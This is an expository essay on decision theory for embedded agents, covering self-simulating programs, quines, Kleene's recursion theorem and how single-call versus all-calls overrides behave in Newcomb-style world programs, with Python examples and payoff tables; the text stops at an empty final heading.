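# Overriding the output of a program that simulates itself

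## An agent that decides by modelling itself

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions, given its beliefs and values. In the textbook version, the agent is outside the situation. Each action leads to a payoff, and the agent takes the action with the highest payoff. This version fits badly when the agent is a program and the situation contains that same program, for instance because a predictor runs a copy of it to find out what it will do. To compare its actions, such an agent has to use a model of the world that includes itself.

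Suppose a program can return either 5 or 10, the value of the banknote it will pick up. Before returning anything, it calculates what each output would earn. To evaluate 10, it runs its model of the world with 10 written in place of its own output. The model also contains a predictor that runs the program's code. Nothing has overwritten that code, so the predictor's copy does its own calculation and returns, say, 5. The model now contains two different outputs, 10 and 5, from one deterministic program on the same input, which could not happen in the real world without a hardware fault. The program still gets a number from the model and compares it with the number for 5 as if both described possible outcomes. Even if the copy returned 10, the evaluation could be unsound, because the copy might return 10 for reasons unrelated to whether 10 pays better.

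Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems that face agents of this kind, contrast someone playing a video game with someone who lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. The player has a function from button presses to results and can look for its maximum. The inhabitant has only an environment, in which her own choice is one more fact. If she can work that fact out, the other choices become hard to evaluate. Probability theory shows the trouble plainly. The chance of a payoff given that she takes 10 is

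P(payoff | 10) = P(payoff and 10) / P(10),

and if she is certain to take 5, both halves of the fraction are zero. Replacing probabilities with formal proofs does not remove the difficulty, which returns there as the five-and-ten problem.

### Functions, programs and world programs

A mathematical function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. A program is a text that a machine can execute, and many different programs can compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrate this with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. They may differ in design, but if both work, both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so anyone who reads the answer off one knows the answer on the other, although no signal passes between them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both calculators "subjunctively depend" on the function they compute. If both calculators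 happen to be pink, however, that is only a coincidence, because the second would still be pink if the owner of the first had bought a green one.

As with the calculators, an agent program's code and input determine its output as firmly as arithmetic determines a sum. If the program in fact returns 5, supposing that it returns 10 means supposing something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and they name the lack of a satisfactory theory of such suppositions as the main drawback of their proposal.

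The agent can suppose without contradiction that it had run some other program, one that simply returns 10. But a predictor who studied the original program would still predict the original program's output. For the prediction to match the action, the agent must also suppose that everyone who predicts the original program predicts as though it behaved like the substitute. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this brings back the question the substitution was meant to avoid.

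The practice of writing out the whole situation as a program that includes the agent goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Dai considers a decision algorithm S that has access to its own source code and to a string X containing all its memories and sensory data. If S returns Y rather than Z on input X, every program that calls S as a subroutine with that input receives Y, and one can trace the difference through the rest of each program's execution. Less directly, the choice also affects any program that calls S′, a different piece of code that always gives the same output as S. The physical universe can then be treated as one more program that runs S somewhere inside it, and the agent's task is to pick the output that makes this program run the way the agent prefers.

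This approach later became known as updateless decision theory, because the agent does not explicitly revise its probabilities when it receives an observation. Dai left two large problems open. The first was how to translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about a program. The second was how an agent should form beliefs about mathematical facts it has not proved, such as whether some S′ matches S. He left the second to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine".

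A year later, Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) simplified the scheme to two deterministic functions that take no input, agent() and world(). The world() function calls agent() and returns a payoff. The agent() function has access to the source code of both, which is possible because a program can contain its own text, by a technique called quining. Demski and Garrabrant call the agent program A() and the world program U().

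U() is a program without parameters that returns a single number, so an action cannot be passed to it as an argument. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), a post that followed Slepnev's, observes that a control problem normally specifies how the outcome depends on something the controller can vary, and that without this the problem looks meaningless. With U(), the agent has to find the dependence itself by working out what U's code does with the values that A returns. The most direct way is to run U and interfere with it as it runs.

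### Overwriting a variable

The theory of causation has a standard account of such interference. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, represents a system as a list of assignments, each of which computes one variable from others. To work out what would happen if someone set the variable X to the value x, one replaces the assignment that computes X with X := x and recomputes everything that depends on X. Pearl writes this operation as do(X = x). *External Validity* (2015) stresses that the rest of the model stays unchanged, and traces the idea to econometric work by Haavelmo in 1943 and by Strotz and Wold in 1960. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, explains that on a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the operation removes the arrows that lead into X.

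Setting a variable differs from observing it. Let Z be the result of a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and let X := Z and Y := X + Z. Someone who observes that X is 1 can infer that Z is also 1, so Y must be 2. Someone who sets X to 1 learns nothing about the coin. Z is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so Y is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5. In half of the cases, X is 1 while Z is 0, a combination that the original assignments never produce. This is acceptable for causal questions, because an experimenter can change X without affecting the coin. But when a program overrides its own output, there is no outside experimenter to make the change.

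Causal models are usually lists of equations, and intervening on a program takes a little more care. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019) defines an intervention on a simulation program as a run in which chosen variables keep given values whatever the program does. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, give code that tries to flip a variable and then checks whether the flip succeeded. If it failed, something outside the program is holding the variable in place, and the program can branch on that. An intervention can therefore change a program's behaviour even when it sets a variable to the value it would have had anyway. This can't happen if a world program only reads the value A returns and uses it in a comparison or a sum.

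Under the main decision theories, an agent should maximise expected payoff, but the theories differ in how they model an action the agent has not taken. Causal decision theory recommends the physical act that would cause the best outcome. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news for the agent to learn it had performed. Functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, recommends the output of the agent's decision function that would lead to the best outcome, counting its effects everywhere that function is computed.

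Yudkowsky and Soares use Pearl's do operator in their formulas for both causal and functional decision theory. A causal agent applies it to a variable for its physical act, while a functional agent applies it to a variable for the output of its decision function, so that the change also affects anyone who computes the same function. The functional agent therefore needs a diagram showing what depends on that output, and they concede that no one has a general method for deriving such a diagram from observation and experiment. A world program already contains part of the diagram, because the calls to A appear in its code.

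### Three small worlds

Each of the following world programs calls A twice, once for a prediction and once for the act. The first is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque one, box B. She may take box B alone or take both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, the predictor has been right 99% of the time. A program can make her exact, simply by letting her run the agent's code, and Slepnev's post contains a version in a few lines that does this. Call it the prediction world:

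```
def prediction_world():
    prediction = A()
    act = A()
    box_B = 1000000 if prediction == "one box" else 0
    extra = 1000 if act == "both boxes" else 0
    return box_B + extra
```

The payoff is 1,000,000 when both calls return "one box" and 1,000 when both return "both boxes". It would be 1,001,000 if the agent were predicted to take one box but took both, and nothing if it were predicted to take both but took one.

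In the matching world the actions are the numbers 5 and 10, and the agent receives the number it takes, provided that the prediction was correct:

```
def matching_world():
    prediction = A()
    act = A()
    return act if act == prediction else 0
```

The LessWrong post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, about the five-and-ten problem, describes a game with nearly the same form as the matching world. The agent makes two choices and wins the corresponding prize if they match. Unlike in the matching world, each call comes with a label showing which choice it is for, so one program could answer the two calls differently.

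The mismatch world turns the condition round and pays a flat 10 for a wrong prediction:

```
def mismatch_world():
    prediction = A()
    act = A()
    return 10 if act != prediction else 0
```

The payoffs of the last two worlds, for every pair of values that the two calls might return, are these:

| Prediction | Act | Matching world | Mismatch world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
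| 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Since A is deterministic and neither call passes it anything, both calls return the same value, and an undisturbed run can only produce the first row or the last. The most an agent can get in the matching world is 10. In the mismatch world every agent gets 0, because no program A can produce the two rows that give 10. A model in which one of the two values has been overwritten can produce any of the four rows.

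### Kinds of override

A's deliberation is the part of A that compares actions by modelling U. An override sets a function's return value instead of letting the function's code determine it. The outer output is the action whose value the deliberating agent sets, which in the three worlds is the value of `act`. An inner run is a run of A's own code inside the model A uses to deliberate, such as the run that produces `prediction`.

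A single-call override changes the output of the outer run, while every inner run still executes its own code. An all-calls override makes every call to A in the model return the imposed value.

Both have precedents in LessWrong discussions. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* writes an override as a wrapper that returns the imposed choice in one labelled situation and otherwise calls the original agent. A commenter there remarked that this was basically Pearl's operator, and so basically causal decision theory, although the wrapper acts on every call that carries the label. The all-calls override came up in the comments on Slepnev's post, where a reader asked what his algorithm, which searches for proofs about agent() and world(), added to a much simpler one. The simpler algorithm would replace every call to agent() in the world program with a constant, run the result for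 each constant, and choose the one with the highest payoff. Slepnev granted that his own added little, with one exception. If world() also calls agent2(), a differently written program that provably returns the same value as agent(), his algorithm takes that call into account. Simple substitution would miss it, because the text of agent2() is different even though it computes the same function. An all-calls override therefore depends on a correct list of the places where the world runs the agent, under whatever name.

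Neither definition specifies how long an inner run may take. Each inner run of A decides by running the model again, which calls A again. A depth limit is the number of nested inner runs after which the program returns a fixed default action.

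## How a program can contain and run itself

An agent program that runs a model of the world needs the text of the world program. Since the world program calls the agent, the agent also needs its own text. The agent's code cannot include a full copy of itself, because that copy would have to include another copy, and so on without end. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* explains that a finite system cannot contain itself as a proper part, but it can contain a description of itself and use that description to simulate itself. For programs, such a description is easy to write, and the whole construction fits on two lines.

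### Building a quine

A quine is a program that produces its own source code without reading it from outside, such as from the file it is saved in. The Python program `print('hello')` outputs the word hello. A program can't output its own full text this way, because the quoted text would have to contain the entire program, including the quoted text, and quoted text is always shorter than the program around it.

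The solution is to quote a template, which is the program's text with a gap where the quotation belongs. In Python, `{!r}` marks a gap in a piece of text, and the command `format` fills the gap with another piece of text, complete with quotation marks. Suppose that the program's last line is `print(template.format(template))`. This line fills the gap in the template with the template itself and prints the result. The first line has to define the template, so it consists of `template = ` followed by a quotation. The template must therefore contain `template = {!r}`, then a line break (which Python writes as `\n` inside quotation marks), then the last line:

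```
template = 'template = {!r}\nprint(template.format(template))'
print(template.format(template))
```

When the program runs, it inserts the quoted template into the gap, which reproduces the first line. The rest of the template is the second line, so the output matches the program's own text character for character. The program contains the template only once but uses it both as the text with the gap and as the text that fills it.

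Printing is only one thing the program can do with the text it has rebuilt. The next program stores the text under the name `source` and counts its characters:

```
template = 'template = {!r}\nsource = template.format(template)\nprint(len(source))'
source = template.format(template)
print(len(source))
```

The output is 138, the length of the program's three lines, including the two line breaks between them. A longer program could run `source`, search it for a word, or insert it into the text of a world program that has a gap for the agent's code. A can get the text of both A and U this way, as Slepnev's agent() does. Functional decision theory also relies on quining.

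Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, extends this to two programs that refer to each other. For any two tasks, there are programs R and S that carry them out, each with access to the full text of both. An agent and a predictor can therefore each have the other's code without an infinite regress. Fenner also points out that a machine computes its own description in the first part of its run, though people often speak as if it had the description from the start. The steps this takes count towards the length of the run.

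The programmer has to supply the program's description of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann, who designed self-reproducing machines, distinguished between a description that a system receives from outside and one that it obtains by inspecting itself. According to *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, a system can simulate itself from a description it receives, but in general it cannot obtain one by inspecting itself.

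### Kleene's recursion theorem

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result behind quines, now known as his second recursion theorem. Programs are texts, so one program can be the input of another. Here run(p, y) is the output of program p on input y, and run(p, x, y) is the output of a program p that takes two inputs, x and y. A program that runs forever on an input has no output there. A partial computable function is one that some program computes, and it may be undefined on some inputs. A total computable function is defined on every input. An equation between two outputs means that both exist and are equal, or that neither exists.

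The proof needs one tool, the s-m-n theorem, which is also Kleene's. It provides a total computable function s that builds an input into a program's text:

run(s(p, x), y) = run(p, x, y).

If p adds its two inputs, for example, then s(p, 5) is a program that adds 5 to its only input. A programmer could produce it by typing `x = 5` at the top of p. Since s edits the text of p without running it, s finishes even if p would run forever. In the theorem's name, m is the number of inputs that s fixes and n is the number it leaves open.

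Kleene's second recursion theorem is the following. For every partial computable function Q(x, y), there is a program e such that, for every y,

run(e, y) = Q(e, y).

Here Q is any task that takes a program text x and some data y. The theorem guarantees that there is a program that performs Q with its own text as x. For a quine, the task is to output x.

The proof is short, and Kavvos (2016), in *Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion*, gives it in this form:

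1. Consider the function Q(s(x, x), y). Since s and Q are computable, some program p computes it, so run(p, x, y) = Q(s(x, x), y) for all x and y.
2. Let e = s(p, p), the program p with its own text built in as the first input.
3. Then run(e, y) = run(s(p, p), y) = run(p, p, y) = Q(s(p, p), y) = Q(e, y).

In step 3, the second equality follows from the s-m-n theorem and the third from the definition of p, both with x = p. The program p corresponds to the template in the quine, its first input to the gap, and s(p, p) to the template with its own text in the gap.

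The proof also shows how to compute e mechanically from the text of a program for Q, but it does little to explain how anyone would think of the proof. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, quotes an account in which students asked Kleene about this, and he replied, perhaps jokingly, that he had just "fiddled around".

The logician Hartley Rogers later restated the theorem in terms of transformations of programs. For any total computable function f that takes a program and returns a program, there is a program e such that e and f(e) compute the same function. To prove this, let Q(x, y) be the output of the program f(x) on input y. Kleene's theorem gives an e with run(e, y) = Q(e, y) = run(f(e), y) for every y. Fenner also derives Kleene's theorem from Rogers's, so the two are equivalent.

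The texts of e and f(e) will usually differ, and the function they both compute may be undefined on every input. Suppose that f takes a program and adds a final instruction that increases its output by 1. No number equals itself plus 1, so the only programs that compute the same function after this change are those that run forever on every input. Rogers's theorem therefore guarantees that e exists, but not that it ever returns anything. This matters for overrides, which are also transformations of programs.

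### Recursion on values and recursion on code

Programmers usually meet self-reference as a function that calls itself. For example, the factorial of y (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to y) is 1 if y is 0, and otherwise y times the factorial of y − 1. To compute this using Kleene's theorem, let Q(x, y) be 1 if y = 0, and otherwise y × run(x, y − 1). The theorem then gives a program e that computes factorials by running itself on smaller numbers.

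This program only runs its own text and uses the value that comes back, so the text of any other program for the factorial function would work in its place. Kavvos calls this kind of recursion extensional. Recursion is intensional if the program can examine its own code, as the program that printed 138 did. Adding a comment to that program (and to its template) would change its output, although a comment has no effect on what the instructions do. Fenner gives another example, a program that accepts its own text and rejects every other input. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) attributes the extra strength of the second theorem to the program's ability to base any decision on its source code, regardless of what function that code computes.

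Kleene's first recursion theorem covers only recursion on values. Its proof builds up a function in stages. For factorials, it starts with a function defined nowhere. Applying the definition once gives the factorial of 0, applying it again adds the factorial of 1, and so on. The result is the least defined function that satisfies the definition, which has values only where the definition forces them.

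A program with access to code can produce outputs that its definition does not force. One example is the rule that a program should output whatever it itself outputs. Every function satisfies this rule, and the least defined one has no values at all. A program that follows the rule naively, by running itself on its input and returning the result, never returns anything. Kavvos presents a construction by Rogers that does produce an output. Rogers defined a transformation f that returns every program unchanged except e, the program that the recursion theorem produces from f itself. For e, f returns a program that always outputs 0. (To recognise e, f needs its own source code, which Kleene's theorem provides.) Since e computes the same function as f(e), e also always outputs 0. So f never changes what any program computes, yet the theorem yields a program with a definite output because of the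 special case in f's code.

An agent that runs its own code inside a model and uses only the returned value uses recursion on values. An agent that searches for proofs about its own code uses recursion on code, and its choice may depend on details of the code's text that don't affect the function it computes. Recursion on code is also closely linked to logic. According to *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb axiom* (2017), the second recursion theorem, expressed as a type in a programming language, has the same form as the Gödel-Löb axiom, a principle about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. The five-and-ten problem depends on the same principle.

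### Source, run and output

A program that has its own source code can always start a run of itself, because any general-purpose language has an interpreter, a program that runs other programs from their texts. But the run may not produce an output, so having its source code does not guarantee that a program can determine what it will do.

One of Fenner's exercises concerns a machine that runs itself on the same input and then gives the opposite answer. With the outputs 5 and 10, and with `own_source` standing for text that the program has rebuilt as a quine does, it looks like this:

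```
def contrary():
    answer = run(own_source)
    return 10 if answer == 5 else 5
```

If `contrary` returned 5, the run inside it would too, because both run the same program. `answer` would then be 5, and `contrary` would return 10. By the same reasoning, if it returned 10, it would return 5. Both cases are impossible, so `contrary` never returns. It has its source and can start the inner run, but that run never produces an output.

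No procedure can read any program's text and always finish with a correct statement of its output. If a procedure that always finishes replaces the interpreter `run` in `contrary`, then `contrary` also finishes, and its output differs from the one the procedure gave. Fenner uses a version of this argument to prove that no procedure can decide, for every machine and every input, whether the machine will accept the input. Some procedures do give correct answers for many programs, and an agent may be one of those programs, depending on how it uses the answer.

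### Why a complete self-simulation never finishes

`contrary` fails to return even without its contradictory last line. A program that runs itself on the same input and repeats the answer unchanged also never returns, for a reason that involves only counting.

Let A be a deterministic program that, on some input, cannot return until it has completed a step-by-step simulation of its own run on that input. Suppose that A returns after t steps. Since A is deterministic, the simulated run also has t steps. Simulating each step takes at least one step, so the simulation takes at least t steps. A also takes at least one step outside the simulation, for example to rebuild its source code or return the answer. Its run therefore has at least t + 1 steps, which contradicts the assumption that it has t, so A never returns.

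A faster computer makes no difference, because the argument depends on the number of steps, not on how long each one takes. A better interpreter would not help either, since the argument holds even for a perfect one. If the interpreter needed ten steps for each simulated step, the run would have to be more than ten times as long as itself.

This applies to an agent in the prediction world, where the call that produces `prediction` runs the same program on the same input. If A evaluates "one box" by running the world program with a single-call override on `act`, it still has to wait for `prediction`, because the override doesn't shorten that run. Unless something cuts the inner run short, the agent never chooses.

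Wolpert proves a related result in a paper on the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our universe is a program running on someone's computer. He considers whether that computer could be inside the universe it simulates. He divides a universe into a computer and its surroundings, and defines g(T, w, n) as the state of both at time T if the surroundings start in state w and the computer starts with program n. He assumes that g is computable and that the computer can run any program on data it reads from its surroundings. For a fixed T, he applies the recursion theorem to g, which gives a program n* whose output on w is g(T, w, n*). A computer loaded with n* will eventually output the state of the whole universe at time T, including its own state at that time. Wolpert claims only that this is logically possible, and he leaves open whether our universe satisfies the assumptions.

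The infinite regress does not prevent this, because the computer finishes after T. Wolpert shows that the delay is unavoidable if the surroundings have more than one possible state. If the computer finished by T, its memory at T would hold an encoding of the whole universe at T. This encoding would include both the memory and the surroundings, so it would be longer than itself.

One of Wolpert's examples shows the delay clearly. The computer stores w and then only counts until T. At T its own state consists of little more than w and the counter, so it can write that state down. It then calculates from w the state of its surroundings at T. Wolpert calls this a mild form of cheating, because the computer does no real work during the period it reports on, and he then gives a version that computes throughout.

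A program can therefore reproduce an earlier part of its own run in full. But an agent deciding what to do needs the end of the run, where it returns an action, and a simulation that has to finish before the agent returns can't reach that far. This obstacle is slightly different from the one in Wolpert's proof, where a computer has to output the complete state of the universe, which would not fit into a part of that universe. An action such as 5 would fit easily, but the agent has too few steps to simulate its run to the end.

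### Ways around the argument

The argument assumes a complete, step-by-step simulation of a deterministic program on the same input. If any of these conditions fails, a program that uses its own code may well finish.

The factorial program runs itself on a smaller number each time. On input 3, it runs itself on 2, which leads to runs on 1 and then on 0, where it returns 1 without another call. Each inner run is shorter than the one that contains it. Wolpert makes a related point about a universal machine U, which can run any other machine. Given its own code and a string w, U computes what it would do on w alone. Its actual input is the pair, so it is simulating a different run from the one it is performing. To simulate its actual run in this way, it would need an infinitely long input. An agent can likewise simulate itself on a different input if each inner run receives a number that shows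 how many levels down it is. A depth limit depends on such a counter. However, the inner run is then no longer strictly the same computation as the outer one, and it may return something else.

A program may also be able to find its output without going through every step, just as one can add the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the result. For example, if a program examines its source code and finds that every loop must end and that it always reaches its only return instruction, `return 5`, it has found its output without simulating anything. Kavvos describes a more modest saving for more complicated programs. Instead of calling itself on an input, a program can use the function s to build the input into its own text, simplify that text, and run it. Computer scientists call this partial evaluation and have used it to generate compilers automatically. It can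 reduce the computation an inner run needs, but if the inner run has to contain the whole outer run, the agent still cannot finish unless the simplification removes the nested call.

Formal proofs are the most general way of skipping steps. A proof of a few lines can show that a program will run forever, which running it could never establish. An agent can also look for proofs about its own code, as Slepnev's agent() does instead of simulating. Fenner demonstrates a limit of proofs with a program R that searches for a proof that R never halts. If R finds such a proof, it halts, which makes the proof's conclusion false. So if the formal system proves only true statements, R never finds a proof and runs forever. The system therefore cannot prove the true statement that R never halts, even though R has its complete source code and can check any proof correctly.

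If A makes random choices, the simulated run may choose differently and stop sooner than the run that contains it, so the two runs need not have the same length. Random cut-offs, a standard way to make nested self-simulation stop, rely on this. The inner run must have its own random numbers, because if A passes down the ones it used, the inner run again takes exactly as many steps as the outer run, and A never returns.

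## Overriding one output or every output of the function

In the prediction world, an agent program A that deliberates with a single-call override on `act` never returns, because the call that produces `prediction` starts the same deliberation again. A depth limit ends the regress. In the code below, `payoff` contains the last three lines of the prediction world. The function `single_call` takes the number of nested inner runs that may still start, and when that number is 0 it returns the default action, "one box":

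```
def payoff(prediction, act):
    box_B = 1000000 if prediction == "one box" else 0
    extra = 1000 if act == "both boxes" else 0
    return box_B + extra

def single_call(depth):
    if depth == 0:
        return "one box"
    prediction = single_call(depth - 1)
    values = {}
    for action in ["one box", "both boxes"]:
        values[action] = payoff(prediction, action)
    return max(values, key=values.get)
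```

The inner run comes before the loop because its inputs don't depend on the action being evaluated, so one run is enough for both actions.

With a depth limit of 1, A() returns `single_call(1)`. The inner run, `single_call(0)`, returns "one box", so box B is full in the agent's model. The agent expects 1,000,000 from one box and 1,001,000 from both, so it takes both. In the real prediction world, each of the two calls runs A in full and returns "both boxes", so the agent receives 1,000. Its forecast was 1,000,000 too high because the predictor in its model ran only the default, while the real predictor runs the full deliberation.

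With a depth limit of 2, the inner run is the depth-1 agent, which returns "both boxes". Box B is therefore empty in the model, so taking one box is worth 0 and taking both is worth 1,000. The agent again takes both, and this time it receives the 1,000 it forecast. The same happens at every greater depth, because every inner run with at least one level left returns "both boxes". If the default were "both boxes", the forecast would be correct from depth 1.

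The result follows from the override, which keeps the prediction fixed while the agent compares its two actions. For any fixed prediction, taking both boxes adds 1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent called Carl, who follows causal decision theory and reasons in the same way. If p is the probability that box B is full, Carl values one box at p × 1,000,000 and both boxes at p × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so he takes both whatever p is. The depth-limited agent gets its p by running a copy of itself. At depth 1, p is 1, and at depth 2 and above it is 0.

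From depth 2 on, the agent could not discover its mistake by comparing its forecasts with its earnings. It correctly calculates the payoff of the action it takes. Its mistake is assigning 0 to taking one box, since a program that returned "one box" would receive 1,000,000. The agent never takes one box, so it never sees a payoff that contradicts the 0. Raising the depth limit from 2 to 2,000 changes only the running time.

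### Overriding every call

Under an all-calls override, both calls in the model return the imposed value. A's code never runs inside the model, so the agent needs no depth limit:

```
def all_calls():
    values = {}
    for action in ["one box", "both boxes"]:
        values[action] = payoff(action, action)
    return max(values, key=values.get)
```

One box is now worth 1,000,000 and both boxes 1,000, the amounts that a program would receive if it always returned that answer. The agent returns "one box", and so does the predictor's copy.

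| Override | Prediction in the model | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Output | Payoff received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-call, no depth limit | never arrives | none | none | none | none |
| Single-call, depth limit 1 | one box | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | both boxes | 1,000 |
| Single-call, depth limit 2 or more | both boxes | 0 | 1,000 | both boxes | 1,000 |
| All-calls | same as the imposed action | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | one box | 1,000,000 |

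The forecast comes true because every call to A returns the same action in the model as in the real run. Let a be the action that the agent finally returns. A is deterministic, so every call to A in the real run returns a. Every call also returned a in the model that the agent used to evaluate a. The rest of the world program is the same code in both cases, so it gives the same payoff. This argument assumes that the override reached every call and that the world program uses only the values that A returns. A world program that measured how long A takes, for instance, might behave differently in the model, where A takes no time.

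The two overrides can disagree even about whether an action deserves consideration. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, imagine that Death, a perfect predictor, has already decided where to meet the agent. She can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If Death is somewhere else, she lives forever, which she values at $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she can talk to the gods first, which is worth $1,501 to her and leaves her $500 ahead. Her payoffs are:

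| Her choice | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

A single-call override fixes Death's location, so the agent compares the three numbers in one column. Because Olympus is the worst choice in every column, the agent goes to Aleppo or Damascus, where Death is waiting, and receives 0. With an all-calls override, the agent compares only the cases in which Death has predicted correctly, which lie on the table's diagonal from the top left. These cases are worth 0, 0 and 500, so the agent climbs Olympus. A depth-limited agent with a single-call override does worse here than in the prediction world, because even its forecast for the action it takes is wrong. At every depth it forecasts 1,000 and receives 0.

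One action dominates another if it is sometimes better and never worse when everything else stays fixed. Causal decision theorists often defend taking both boxes because it dominates taking one. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this argument depends on what one holds fixed. Taking both boxes dominates if the prediction is fixed, but taking one box dominates if the match between prediction and act is fixed. Each override thus has its own notion of dominance, so we can't use dominance to decide which override is correct.

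### An override as a hardware fault

One can also write the single-call override into the world program itself:

```
def prediction_world_with_fault(imposed):
    prediction = A()
    act = A()
    act = imposed
    return payoff(prediction, act)
```

A runs both times, and the line `act = imposed` then discards the second result. Pearl's operation replaces the assignment that computes a variable, while this program runs the assignment and then overwrites the result. Both methods give the same payoff as long as A returns.

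Something like this can happen to a real machine. Suppose that A returns "one box" and that the predictor, who ran the same code, has filled box B. As the machine chooses, a cosmic ray flips a bit in its memory, and the machine takes both boxes. If the predictor could not foresee the ray, the machine gets 1,001,000. The program above models this event correctly. An agent that could change its action after the prediction, in a way that no predictor could foresee, should use this model and take both boxes.

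A cannot change its own act without also changing the output of the predictor's run. If its programmer added an instruction to switch to both boxes at the last moment, the predictor's run would execute that instruction too. Overriding a single call is therefore the right model only if something outside A's code can change the act. Whether anything can is a factual question about the machine and its surroundings, and the two sides in the dispute over Newcomb's problem could agree on the answer and still disagree about what is rational.

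Yudkowsky and Soares use a cosmic ray in an argument against evidential decision theory. An agent must take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a ray reverses her choice, and she then needs a $1,000 medical check-up. If she believes that she almost always takes $1, taking $100 would be evidence that a ray had struck her, which would mean a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1. An agent that overrides its own output leaves the probability of a ray unchanged and takes the $100. The evidential agent mistakes an ordinary choice for a sign of a fault. In the prediction world, an agent using the single-call override makes the opposite mistake, treating a situation that only a fault could produce as the result of an ordinary choice.

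### The token and the type

Yudkowsky and Soares compare functional decision theory with causal decision theory using the distinction between types and tokens, which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced. The word "banana" contains one letter a if one counts types of letter, and three if one counts tokens, the individual occurrences. A causal agent intervenes on a token, the particular act she is about to perform, whereas a functional agent intervenes on the type, the output of her decision function for a given input, wherever anyone computes it. Soares and Levinstein summarize this as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action", and add that the theory still tells the agent which action to perform, not which algorithm to have.

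Two tokens of one type can also be the moves of two people, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Two people who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the four payoffs of the prediction world, with the twin's move in place of the prediction.

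Yudkowsky and Soares express the two theories in nearly identical formulas. P is the agent's probability distribution over the variables in her model, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is what she has observed, and V is the payoff. E stands for the expected value. A causal agent takes the action a that gives the highest value of

E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x),

where Act is her physical action and Obs is her observation. For a functional agent, let N be the variable that stands for the output of functional decision theory on the inputs P, G and x. She takes the action a that gives the highest value of

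E(V | do(N = a)).

P must therefore contain variables for the outputs of mathematical functions. One such variable might stand for 6288 + 1048, and a sensible agent would put most of its probability on 7336.

Their first idea was a new operator, `true`, that would revise P as if any given logical sentence were true. With it, one could ask how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They do not know how to define it, so they assume that the agent already has the graph G and use Pearl's operator on that. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from N to the act and to the prediction, so setting N changes both. Fiona, their functional agent, faces a predictor who is right 99% of the time. She calculates an expected value of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

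Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* leaves out the graph and states the theory in terms of what would happen if the agent's decision algorithm were to output a different choice. This is simpler, but applying the theory then requires knowing which statements of that form are true.

The other difference between the two formulas concerns observations. A causal agent conditions her probabilities on what she sees. A functional agent uses the observation as an input to the function, so a different observation gives her a different variable to set. This matters when the world program calls A on several inputs. In a version of Newcomb's problem by Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B if she predicts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full:

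```
def transparent_world():
    prediction = A("full")
    box_B = 1000000 if prediction == "one box" else 0
    seen = "full" if box_B > 0 else "empty"
    act = A(seen)
    extra = 1000 if act == "both boxes" else 0
    return box_B + extra
```

Suppose the agent sees a full box and overrides only A("full"). Imposing "one box" gives 1,000,000. Imposing "both boxes" leaves box B empty, so the model calls A("empty"), which the override does not cover. To deliberate about an empty box, that run needs A("full"), which deliberates about a full box again. The regress returns, even though the override has set every call with the input "full".

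Yudkowsky and Soares avoid it by having Fiona assign a probability q to taking both boxes when she sees an empty one, instead of running A("empty"). If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box when box B is full is worth 990,000 + 10q, and taking both is worth 10,010 + 990q. One box is better for every q between 0 and 1, so Fiona doesn't need to know q. Another way to avoid it is to override the whole policy, a list that gives an output for every observation, so that no call to A runs its own code. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer this form of the theory. If the predictor is always right, a policy that takes one box when box B is full earns 1,000,000, a policy of always taking both earns 1,000, and a policy that takes both only when box B is full earns 0.

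In the transparent version, an override on the type can also be very different from imagining an act. When the agent evaluates taking both boxes on seeing them full, one box is empty in her model, so the act never occurs there. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point in *On Functional Decision Theory* about a blackmail case, where refusing to pay is advantageous because the blackmail then probably never happens. He recommends that the theory drop all talk of what would happen if the agent performed the act and ask instead what would happen if functional decision theory gave that output for that problem, which he considers a different question.

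### Naming an output and computing it

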